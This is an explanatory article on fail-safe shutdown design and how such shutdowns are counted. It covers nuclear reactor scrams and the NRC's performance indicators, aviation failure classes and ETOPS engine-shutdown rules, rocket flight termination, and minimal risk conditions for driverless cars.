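Both designs work on the same principle as a railway signal that turns red when a wire breaks. In US regulations, Criterion 23 of 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A, makes this a general rule for reactor protection systems. If the system is disconnected, loses electricity or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation, it must fail into a safe state or into "a state demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis".

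Designers need the second option because the protection system also starts emergency equipment, which can do harm if it starts when it isn't needed. For example, the sprays that cool the containment building after an accident could soak electrical equipment. Some plants therefore use a spray signal that requires power, so that a power cut cannot set off the sprays. The designer then has to show why this is acceptable.

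### Why stopping the chain reaction is not enough

When uranium atoms split, they leave radioactive fragments. These keep decaying after a scram, and the control rods have no effect on the heat they give off, which engineers call decay heat. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for it in 1948:

P = 0.0622 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before the scram, t is the time since the scram and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Suppose a reactor has produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for about 1,000 MW of electricity, for a year. One hour after a scram:

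P = 0.0622 × 3,000 × (0.1944 − 0.0316) ≈ 30 MW

The table gives the results for other times. The last column shows how much water the heat could boil away if the water were already at its boiling point at normal air pressure.

| Time after the scram | Decay heat | Share of full power | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 76 MW | 2.5% | 122 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 30 MW | 1.0% | 48 tonnes |
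| 1 day | 13 MW | 0.4% | 21 tonnes |
| 1 week | 7 MW | 0.2% | 11 tonnes |
| 30 days | 4 MW | 0.1% | 6 tonnes |

The formula is only a rough fit, and designers use more detailed methods. But it shows that the heat falls by 99 per cent in the first hour and then takes most of a day to halve, so operators cannot simply wait for the fuel to cool.

Under the 2016 design requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reactor is in a safe state after an incident if it is subcritical and the plant's fundamental safety functions can be "maintained stable for a long time". Those functions are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel and confining radioactive material. A scram performs only the first. The IAEA uses a separate term, controlled state, for a plant that can perform all three for long enough to reach a safe state. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do not specify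 how long a safe state must last.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows the difference between shutdown and failure. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered automatic scrams in the three reactors that were running. It also cut off outside power, so diesel generators powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. All three cores melted over the following days, although the scrams had worked.

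At Unit 1, a fail-safe design made things worse. The unit had condensers that could cool the reactor without pumps, but their valves were set to close if the leak detection circuit lost power, in case a pipe had burst. A Japanese government investigation concluded that the valves closed for this reason when the power failed. A reactor's cooling has to be fail-operational, in the terms used for the steer-by-wire car, even though its shutdown system can be fail-safe.

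### How the NRC counts scrams

The NRC began its current system of supervision, the Reactor Oversight Process, in April 2000. Plants report data every quarter for a set of performance indicators, and poor results bring more attention from the regulator. One indicator is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours:

value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours critical in the last four quarters

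The detailed rules are in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. It explains that 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80 per cent availability. In its worked example, a reactor has 5 unplanned scrams in 8,568 critical hours:

5 × 7,000 ÷ 8,568 ≈ 4.1

This puts the reactor in the white band, the second of four. The table shows how many scrams each band allows for the same number of critical hours.

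| Band | Value | Scrams in 8,568 hours | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | Normal oversight |
| White | Above 3.0 | 4 to 7 | Oversight may increase |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | 8 to 30 | The NRC takes specific action |
| Red | Above 25.0 | 31 or more | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The guideline gives no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single scram could turn the indicator white. With 2,300 hours, for example, one scram would give a value of 7,000 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 3.04.

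A white result means that a plant is unusual, not necessarily dangerous. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the regulator set the green limit so that about 95 per cent of plants would have stayed within it in the past. It based the two higher limits on risk models of actual plants. The yellow band starts at the scram rate that would raise the estimated frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and the red band at the rate that would raise it by 1 in 10,000.

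### Which shutdowns count

The indicator measures how often something upsets the plant, not how often the protection system makes a mistake, so a scram counts whether it follows a real equipment failure, a human error or a spurious signal. The EU's list of railway accident precursors, by contrast, leaves out signals that wrongly turn red. The NRC has good reason to count spurious scrams, because after every scram the plant depends on its cooling systems to remove the decay heat.

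Planned scrams do not count because they don't indicate how often the plant's normal operation is disturbed. Operators often finish a routine shutdown with a manual scram at low power, and they sometimes scram a reactor to test the protection system. NEI's guideline also excludes shutdowns ahead of an outside threat, such as a tornado or a fire near the transmission lines.

Other manual scrams do count. If a pump fails and an operator scrams the reactor, the plant has had the same upset as if the automatic system had acted a minute later. Leaving out manual scrams would make a plant with quick operators appear to have fewer upsets than one with slow operators.

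Plants can ask for a ruling when the guideline is unclear. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* include these cases:

| What happened | Did it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2003 blackout in North America tripped several reactors | Yes | The rules have no exemption for outside causes |
| During a planned shutdown, operators scrammed at 28% power over a suspected fault that proved minor | Yes | The procedure called for a scram at 25% |
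| A control rod dropped during tests at Salem 2 in 2003, and operators then scrammed the reactor | No | The reactor was already subcritical |
| After a software error raised the power at Oconee 3 in 2004, the control system inserted rods and made the reactor subcritical | No | The rods moved at normal speed, so this was not a scram |

The Oconee shutdown did not count, even though it was unplanned and came from a fault, while the operators who scrammed at 28 per cent power were only being careful and theirs did. Both rulings follow from the definitions, but they show that the indicator is a poor guide to whether a particular shutdown was a good decision.

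A slow shutdown can count under another indicator, for unplanned power changes, which includes most changes of more than 20 per cent of full power that begin within 72 hours of discovering a problem. The consequences are milder than for a scram because the limit for green is 6.0 instead of 3.0, and there is no yellow or red band.

### The dispute over manual scrams

The industry objected just before the new oversight process started. Senior managers from both sides met on 28 March 2000 to discuss the objection (NRC, 2002). The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) explains the industry's concern that counting manual scrams could "send the wrong message" to managers and operators, and that operators might then make less cautious decisions when a manual scram was needed.

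Suppose a plant has already had three scrams in the past year when a pump that supplies water to the steam generators fails. The operator can scram the reactor immediately or spend a minute trying to start a spare pump. If the spare starts, the plant avoids a fourth scram and stays green. If it does not, the water level falls until the reactor scrams automatically. The plant is then less safe than if the operator had scrammed the reactor immediately, because less water is left to carry away the decay heat.

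This incentive is limited because an automatic scram counts as much as a manual one. Waiting helps the plant's record only if the problem goes away or the operator can shut down more slowly. A plant would also stay green after a single scram if it had no others. But the industry did not need to show that operators would often delay, since one delay in a serious accident could be enough to justify its concern.

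The industry proposed replacing the indicator with "unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours". This would have counted any unplanned shutdown, by any method, that responded to abnormal conditions and took the reactor from critical to a shutdown mode within 15 minutes. An operator would have gained nothing by inserting the rods over ten minutes instead of scramming. But a manual scram in response to a fault would still have counted, and an operator could still have avoided the count by waiting or by taking more than 15 minutes to shut down.

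The NRC agreed to a six-month pilot, which began in October 2000. Volunteer plants with a total of 21 reactors reported data for the proposed indicators while the NRC continued to assess them on the existing ones. The pilot also covered a related pair of indicators for scrams in which a plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC and the industry had agreed on five criteria in advance.

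| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the old and new scram indicators give different data? | Both recorded the same eight scrams |
| Do the data on lost heat removal match past experience? | Two events against an expected 2.42, though plants had reported neither under the existing guidance |
| Can plants report the data accurately? | Probably not without changes to the wording |
| Does the new indicator reduce unintended consequences? | No |
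| Does it add to the reporting burden? | Not in itself, but one of the clarifications it needed might |

The pilot alone gave little reason to prefer either scram indicator. Stronger evidence came from a separate review by NRC staff of all 92 scrams that the industry reported in 2000. The staff found that the new indicator would probably have missed 13 of them, or 14 per cent. With a simple clarification, it would have counted six of those 13, but the working group could not find a simple and effective clarification for the other seven.

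In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the existing scram indicator. It concluded that the replacement would miss some scrams, be harder to report accurately and not resolve the concern about manual scrams. It thought the replacement would, if anything, probably increase the potential for unintended consequences. The NRC did adopt the pilot's clearer definition of a loss of normal heat removal.

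### What the pilot could show about operators

The pilot was a reasonable way to compare two definitions, because the plants applied both to the same events. Even for this purpose it was small. If the new indicator misses 13 scrams in every 92, the probability that it would still catch all eight scrams in the pilot is:

(79 ÷ 92)⁸ ≈ 0.30

So there was about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no difference even if the new indicator missed one scram in seven. The NRC was right to look at a full year of records as well.

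The pilot could not show whether counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate. The NRC still judged the volunteers on the old indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so operators had the same reason to avoid a manual scram as before. The review of the 92 scrams could not settle the question either, because it could not include scrams that operators had avoided.

A better test would have looked at operators' decisions instead of totals. Researchers could have searched plant records for cases where procedures called for a manual scram and measured how long operators took to act. They could also have given crews the same faults in a training simulator, telling some crews that manual scrams would count against the plant and others that they would not. A trial in real plants would have been harder, because the NRC would have had to stop counting manual scrams at some of them.

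The NRC therefore based its decision on the weaknesses of the proposed replacement. The decision does not show that the industry's fear was unfounded, but the industry had no data to show that it was justified. The scram at 28 per cent power, on which the NRC posted a ruling in May 2001, is the kind of case the industry had in mind. If the operators had waited until the power reached 25 per cent, and the fault had proved just as minor, the scram would not have counted.

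### Scrams with complications

The main indicator counts every unplanned scram equally, whether or not the plant had trouble cooling the fuel afterwards. A separate NRC indicator was meant to pick out the harder cases by counting scrams with a loss of normal heat removal, in which the usual cooling path was unavailable. On that path, steam goes to the main condenser, which turns it back into water, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators or the reactor.

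Plants continued to ask what the indicator covered, even after the new definition. In July 2007 the NRC replaced it with one for unplanned scrams with complications. A scram counts as complicated if there was a significant problem in any of six areas:

- controlling the chain reaction
- tripping the turbine in a pressurised water reactor, or controlling the pressure in a boiling water reactor
- supplying power to the emergency electrical system
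- emergency injection of water, if it had to start
- the availability of the main feedwater system
- the need for further emergency procedures

A plant's complicated-scram indicator turns white if the plant has more than one complicated scram in four quarters. Suppose a reactor has two scrams in 8,568 critical hours, both of which count as complicated because of a loss of main feedwater. Its main indicator is 2 × 7,000 ÷ 8,568 ≈ 1.6, which is green, but its complicated-scram indicator is 2, which is white. The complicated-scram indicator has no yellow or red band because the NRC could not link the number of complicated scrams directly to risk.

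The NRC tested the new indicator on past events. For the periods it examined between 2003 and 2006, the indicator identified every scram that the NRC's programmes had treated as a significant event, wherever there was enough information to tell. On industry data from 1995 to 2000, the indicator would have turned white for about 5 per cent of plants. These tests suggest that the indicator can identify serious scrams, but they don't show that it can predict them.

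### Lighter oversight and a proposal to drop an indicator

Unplanned scrams have become much less common since the dispute. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported that the yearly number since 2020 was about half that in the first five years of the oversight process, despite a slight rise towards 2024. Some reactors closed over this period, but the decline per reactor was essentially the same. The NRC also records accident sequence precursors, which are events or faults that increase the risk of core damage, and their yearly number fell by about 60 per cent.

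These trends are some indirect evidence against the industry's fear. If operators had often avoided necessary scrams, some of the underlying problems would probably have grown into precursors, but precursors became rarer. The evidence is weak because plants also improved their equipment and maintenance, which could have hidden a small change in operators' behaviour.

King, the NRC's executive director for operations, argued that scram data are a good measure because they are objective and generally not open to interpretation. This is mostly true, but at Salem in 2003 the NRC's own inspectors thought the scram should count and the plant's owner disagreed. Slides from NEI (2024) show that the industry was still asking for clearer guidance on the main indicator.

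On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce its routine inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the vote, along with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. King put the existing programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, so a 38 per cent cut would leave about 1,250. The NRC cited the industry's better performance, advances in technology, and instructions from Congress and the president to make oversight more efficient. Every operating plant keeps its two resident inspectors.

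As part of the changes, King recommended ending the separate inspection procedure for checking the indicator data that plants report, and moving its important parts into other procedures. Inspectors had found few errors, and very few of those would have changed a plant's oversight. Still, a falling scram count was one reason for having fewer inspections, so the accuracy of that count now matters more.

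In April 2026 the industry proposed dropping the indicator for scrams with complications. Riti (2026), in the NEI paper *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues that it duplicates other oversight, because every complicated scram is already in the main count and NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram. The indicator's threshold is not based on risk, and its criteria are hard to apply. Since 2022, four of the eight requests for rulings on any indicator have been about this one. Riti adds that the criteria do not suit some designs, such as the AP1000, which can cool itself after a scram without pumps.

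The argument about duplication is only partly convincing. The main indicator includes the same scrams, but it gives the same count for a plant that had two simple ones and a plant that twice lost its main feedwater. Inspectors would notice the difference, as Riti points out, and an inspection can reveal far more than a count. But the public and other plants would lose a simple way to see which scrams had been difficult. The problem with the AP1000 is easier to fix, and NEI has separately proposed different criteria for that design.

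Riti's paper mentions a concern that the earlier indicator discouraged operators from scramming, but it does not claim that this one does. Dropping this indicator would leave the incentive from 2000 in place, because manual scrams would still count in the main indicator.

The NRC has been cautious. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records that the NRC acknowledged at the April meeting that it had received the paper, along with another that proposed dropping an index of how well safety systems perform. The NRC had already given up a plan to revise all the indicators together and was reviewing them case by case. The new inspection procedures were due to take effect on 1 July 2026, and the status of the two papers was on the agenda for the 23 July meeting, according to the NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026).

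## Aircraft, which cannot stop in flight

An aeroplane in flight has no equivalent of a scram, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. If something fails, the crew must keep flying to a runway, which may be hours away. The crew can still switch off individual parts, such as an engine or an autopilot, and aviation rules classify each shutdown by its effect on the rest of the flight.

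An order to stop can hold only aircraft that have not yet taken off. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, held nearly all departures nationwide for about five hours, after new technology overloaded old air traffic control equipment and caused gaps in radar and communications. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop* (2026), more than 3,500 aeroplanes were already in the air. Controllers still had to guide these down using the faulty equipment. At least 827 flights diverted, 670 of them back to the airport they had left.

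### Failures and failure conditions

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way for manufacturers to show that a large aeroplane's systems are safe enough. It defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", which covers both loss of function and malfunction. An autopilot has failed if it switches itself off when it was supposed to stay on, or if it steers the wrong way. The document calls a mistake by a pilot, mechanic or designer an "error", which can cause a failure but does not count as one.

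A failure condition is the effect on the aeroplane and the people in or near it. It can result from several failures or errors together, and it depends on the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. An engine that stops just after take-off causes a very different failure condition from one that stops while the aeroplane is parked, even though the failure is the same.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines both terms in almost the same words in its guidance for CS-25, the European certification rules for large aeroplanes. Both regulators sort failure conditions by severity and require more severe conditions to be rarer. Neither has a class of "safe failures" like the one in IEC 61508.

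| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
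| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aeroplanes of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. At the maximum permitted rates, a major failure condition would occur about 750 times in those hours and a hazardous one seven or eight times. A catastrophic one would have a 7 per cent chance of occurring at least once.

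A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is, so a manufacturer cannot meet this requirement by relying on one extremely reliable part.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million for all systems together. They then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally:

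0.0000001 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

The assumption of 100 conditions was for convenience, because checking the sum of every hazard was impractical. A modern aeroplane with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still miss the original target. The FAA keeps the numbers because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records, but it does not treat them as accident targets. It will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

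Europe kept the British "hazardous" class of failure, but the US rule lacked it until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* added it in August 2024.

### Losing a function and getting it wrong

Before engineers know how an aeroplane's systems will be built, they carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list each function of the aeroplane and consider what would happen if it were lost and what would happen if it malfunctioned. They do this early because the answers determine how much backup the systems need.

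Take the attitude display, which shows pilots whether the aeroplane is level. In cloud they have no horizon to look at, so they depend on it completely. Each pilot has a main display, and a smaller standby instrument sits between them. A typical assessment might come out like this:

| What happens in cloud | What the pilots know | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| One main display goes blank | They can see that it is blank | Minor |
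| Both main displays go blank | They can see this and use the standby | Major |
| One main display is wrong | Nothing, unless they compare instruments | Hazardous |
| Both main displays are wrong in the same way | Nothing, and the displays agree | Catastrophic |

A pilot will look at another instrument if a screen goes blank, but may follow the screen into a dive if it shows false readings. The silent fault in the third row must therefore be 10,000 times rarer than the obvious loss in the first.

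This gives designers a strong reason to make equipment switch itself off when it may be faulty. Suppose a display shows a wrong attitude once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit for a hazardous condition. The designer adds a monitor that blanks the screen in 99 per cent of these cases, so an undetected error occurs once in 10 million hours, which just meets the limit. Even if the monitor also blanks a healthy screen once in 10,000 hours, the display goes blank about once in 9,000 hours, well within the limit for a minor condition. The design would be much safer than before, even though about ten out of eleven blank screens would be unneeded.

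The advantage of a warning disappears if the warning fails too. Where an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the FAA requires the combination of the failure and the loss of its warning to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. A failure that occurs once in a million hours is therefore acceptable only if the chance that its warning has already failed is at most 1 in 1,000. If the warning circuit breaks once in 100,000 hours, a person or an automatic test has to check it every 100 hours.

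Designers also have to assess false warnings. They may suppress a genuine warning for a time, for instance during take-off, when distracting the crew can be more dangerous than leaving them uninformed.

The lower rating for an announced failure depends on the crew responding correctly. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. If specialists agree that pilots will recognise the warning and can respond without too much work, the analysis may treat the response as successful. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The 2024 edition follows an instruction from Congress to document pilots' response times more clearly.

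### One failure during an automatic landing

In thick fog, an autopilot may have to land the aeroplane because the pilots will not see the runway until the last few seconds, if at all. Certification rules distinguish two kinds of automatic landing system by what the system does after a failure.

An aircraft operating manual quoted in *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, a thread on a pilots' forum, defines fail-passive and fail-operational systems. After a failure, a fail-passive system leaves the aeroplane in trim and without significant deviation from its path, but does not complete the landing. The remaining part of a fail-operational system can complete the approach, the flare (when the nose comes up just before touchdown) and the landing.

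A fail-operational system also has an alert height. The FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999) defines this as the height above which the crew would abandon the approach if a redundant part of the system failed. Suppose the alert height is 100 feet and the aeroplane is descending through fog at about 12 feet per second. The table shows what happens if one autopilot channel fails.

| Height at the failure | Fail-passive system | Fail-operational system |
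|---|---|---|
| 300 feet, 25 seconds before touchdown | Stops flying the approach, and the crew climbs away | Could still land, but the crew climbs away |
| 80 feet, 6 or 7 seconds before touchdown | Stops flying the approach, and the crew climbs away unless they can see enough to land | Lands the aeroplane using the remaining channel |

During an approach, the closest equivalent to stopping is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. It ends the dangerous part of the approach and gives the crew time to think, although they still have to land somewhere. If a fail-operational landing system loses its backup channel at 300 feet, a go-around is the better choice even though the system still works, because it would have to run for another 25 seconds without a backup. At 80 feet, it is better to continue the landing, because the remaining channel has to work for only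 a few more seconds and a go-around so close to the ground has its own risks.

A fail-passive system behaves correctly if it shuts down at 80 feet and leaves the aeroplane flying straight. But the pilot may then have less than seven seconds to notice, look for the runway and decide what to do, so airlines are allowed to use such systems only when the visibility gives the pilot a reasonable chance of taking over.

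EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* requires the total loss of a fail-operational landing system below the alert height to be extremely remote. After the first failure, the system must behave as a fail-passive one, so that a second failure would not make the aeroplane deviate from its path. EASA also calls for special precautions against "simultaneous disengagement" of the redundant parts.

### Four generators in failsafe mode

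Boeing found a fault of this kind in the 787 airliner during laboratory testing. Each of the aircraft's generators has a control unit that enters a failsafe mode when something goes wrong. A software counter inside the unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which triggers this mode.

The FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2015) explains the danger. The 787 has four main control units, one for each generator on the engines. If all four were switched on at the same time, they would all go into failsafe mode 248 days later, and the aeroplane would lose all alternating-current (AC) power "regardless of flight phase". The FAA concluded that this could lead to loss of control, and issued the directive without waiting for public comment.

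The directive does not describe the counter, but 248 days is about how long a common type takes to overflow if it counts hundredths of a second:

2,147,483,647 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.6 days

Four generators gave no protection against this common cause, because their control units ran the same software and could start counting at the same moment. The FAA's definition of a single failure covers this case because it includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent.

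The shutdown of one generator could reasonably have counted as a safe failure, because three others would still have been running. The mistake is apparent only when considering the whole aircraft.

Turning the power off and on again resets the counter. Airlines had to do this at least every 120 days, and the FAA estimated that it took one hour of work, or $85, each time. For a permanent fix, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install new software in the six control units on each affected aircraft. The fault was discovered in a laboratory rather than in flight, and an airliner rarely stays powered for eight months without a break, so the risk on any one flight was probably small. But those breaks came from ordinary maintenance, which nobody had scheduled to reset the counter.

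### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers also stopped protecting the aeroplane against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

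The final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, published in July 2012, reconstructs what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot at the controls soon pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously as the aeroplane nears 38,000 feet |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain, who had been resting, returns to the cockpit |
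| 02:14:28 | The aeroplane hits the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board |

Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. If the pilots had held the nose angle and engine power roughly steady, the aeroplane would probably have stayed under control until then.

The autopilot itself did what its designers intended. It could not fly safely on contradictory speed readings, so it switched off and sounded an alarm. It left the aeroplane in nearly level flight, much as a fail-passive landing system would. But the crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in turbulence, with more sensitive controls than usual. The cockpit displays showed that the autopilot was off, but gave no clear message that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds.

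The stall warning also stopped when the stall was at its worst. It depends on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, and the computers rejected their readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed rose and the warning started again. Rejecting doubtful data is normally sensible, but here it could have led the pilot to think that pulling back was helping.

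The BEA criticised the assumption that a crew will keep control at first and then quickly diagnose the problem. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the assumption was usually right, but that is not enough for a catastrophic failure condition. If the speeds became unreliable once in 100,000 flight hours and 1 crew in 100 then lost control, there would be a fatal accident every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate.

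Recording the event simply as a successful disconnection followed by pilot error would be misleading, because the disconnection was safe only if the crew could take over. The assessment of the autopilot relied on that, so it should also have tested whether a surprised crew at cruising altitude could take over.

### Counting engine shutdowns

Crews sometimes shut down an engine on purpose, for example when the oil pressure is falling and the engine may destroy itself. A twin-engine airliner can fly on the other engine, but it then has no spare. Regulators therefore count engine shutdowns and use the rate to decide how far from an airport a type of aeroplane may fly.

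The rules are called ETOPS, short for extended operations. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) placed some of their definitions in the general part of the federal aviation regulations. PilotsCafe's reference page *In-flight shutdown (IFSD)* reproduces the definition of an in-flight shutdown, which occurs when an engine stops working in the air and is shut down, "whether self induced, flightcrew initiated or caused by an external influence".

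Shutdowns that the crew chose therefore count, just as manual scrams count for a nuclear plant. A shutdown counts even if the crew restarts the engine moments later and it runs normally for the rest of the flight. The definition excludes two kinds of event:

- an engine that goes out and immediately relights automatically
- an engine that does not deliver the desired thrust but keeps running

Under the second exclusion, crews can avoid a counted shutdown by leaving a faulty engine idling. This may be sensible, since an idling engine can still drive a generator, but it may also damage the engine further. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the certification rules, partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers that rely on service experience to list cases of lost or uncontrolled thrust as well as shutdowns, and generally to correct their causes. The list may omit planned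 shutdowns during flight training.

The appendix then limits the rate over the past 12 months for every aeroplane in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. Suppose 200 such aeroplanes each fly 4,000 hours a year. With two engines each, they accumulate 1.6 million engine-hours. If their engines had 24 shutdowns, the rate is:

24 ÷ 1,600,000 × 1,000 = 0.015 per 1,000 engine-hours

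The last column below assumes that the aeroplane flies at 400 knots on one engine in still air.

| Approved time from an airport | Maximum rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns allowed in this fleet | Distance on one engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 80 | 1,480 km |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 32 | 2,220 km |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 16 | More than 2,220 km |

With 24 shutdowns, the type can qualify for no more than 180 minutes unless the manufacturer shows that further changes would lower the rate. If 8 of the 24 were precautions by the crew and the rules didn't count them, the rate would fall to 0.01 and the type could qualify for a longer time, even though its engines would be no more reliable. The airline also needs its own approval, and other limits, such as how long the cargo fire extinguishers last, can reduce the permitted time.

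A simple calculation shows why the limits tighten with distance. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, either engine can stop first, and the other then has to run for three hours:

2 × 0.00002 × 0.00002 × 3 = 2.4 double shutdowns per billion flight hours

This is close to the limit for a catastrophic condition. Halving the shutdown rate makes a double shutdown a quarter as likely, which allows a longer diversion. But the calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could make a double shutdown much more likely than calculated.

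The rate is also a rough measure for a new type. A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. Over 250,000 hours, two shutdowns give a rate of 0.008 per 1,000 engine-hours and three give 0.012, so one crew's cautious shutdown could delay approval for the longest routes. As with scrams, this could discourage necessary shutdowns, but an individual crew has less reason to care because the count covers the worldwide fleet, not just their airline's aircraft.

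### Flight termination

A rocket that has gone off course cannot land or turn back, and it may be flying toward a town. Most large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which deliberately ends the flight by shutting down the engines or setting off explosives that break open the fuel tanks. An officer on the ground can send the command, or an onboard computer can trigger the system when the rocket crosses a preset boundary.

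If the system destroys a stray rocket in time, the safety function has succeeded even though the launch has failed. The operator loses the rocket and its cargo, but the debris falls in an area that the planners kept clear.

US launch rules (14 CFR 450.145) require a "highly reliable" flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999, at 95 per cent confidence. This allows one failure in 1,000 demands, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in IEC 61508. Testing alone could hardly prove it. To reach 95 per cent confidence, an operator would need this many successes in a row without a failure:

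log(0.05) ÷ log(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Operators therefore combine tests of the parts with analysis of the design.

The system also has to act quickly enough. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket lost control and the onboard system fired its explosives, but the rocket took roughly another 40 seconds to break up. Like the valve that closes in 16 seconds when the limit is 15, the system acted too slowly to meet its requirement. SpaceX had to redesign it before the next flight.

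The 0.999 figure applies only to terminating a flight when necessary. A mistaken termination can also kill people, particularly if the explosives go off while workers are near the rocket or soon after launch. Earlier FAA rules, since replaced, covered both dangers by requiring that no single failure could stop the system from working or set it off in a way that endangered the public. A mistaken termination over empty ocean mostly harms the operator, so a regulator concerned with public safety has less reason to limit it.

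Safety officials terminated the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in this way in May 2017. About four minutes into the flight, they lost data from the rocket, and their procedures required them to end the flight. Rocket Lab later traced the loss to ground equipment that a contractor had misconfigured, and found that the rocket had been flying normally. The termination was a spurious trip in terms of real danger, but it was still the right decision because the officials could no longer tell whether the rocket was on course.

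Uncrewed aircraft use similar systems, usually to cut the motors or release a parachute before the aircraft leaves its permitted area. SORA is a method that European authorities use to assess the risk of drone flights. Its 2019 version required that drones flying near crowds or other places that need extra protection leave their planned area no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. If a drone would otherwise stray once in 1,000 hours, its termination system needs a reliability of at least 0.9, which is far easier to achieve than 0.999.

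A mistaken termination can do more harm with a drone than with a rocket over the ocean. Cutting the motors over a field usually destroys only the drone, but over a busy street it drops several kilograms onto whoever is below. The designer has to choose between a parachute, a motor cut-off that works only outside certain areas, and a route that avoids flying over people.

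## Driverless vehicles that stop in traffic

Unlike an aeroplane, a driverless car can stop within seconds, and its designers rely on this when something goes wrong. But other drivers may run into a car that stops on a public road, and the stopped car may hold up a bus or an ambulance. Regulators have mostly counted crashes, so many of these stops barely appear in official statistics.

### What a minimal risk condition is

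The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that makes a crash less likely when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. Either a human or the automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that do all the driving, can bring the vehicle to this condition.

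A driverless car may have to end its trip because a part has failed or because it is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. In the second case the car may have no fault, as with the functional insufficiencies that ISO 26262 does not cover.

A minimal risk manoeuvre is what the automated driving system does to reach the minimal risk condition. This may mean only braking, or it may mean crossing two lanes and parking.

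BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, from the British vocabulary, stresses that the right kind of stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might stop immediately. BSI's March 2022 version mentioned only the risk of a collision, while FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), which uses the same two examples, refers to "a collision or other loss". The broader wording could cover harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the stopped vehicle.

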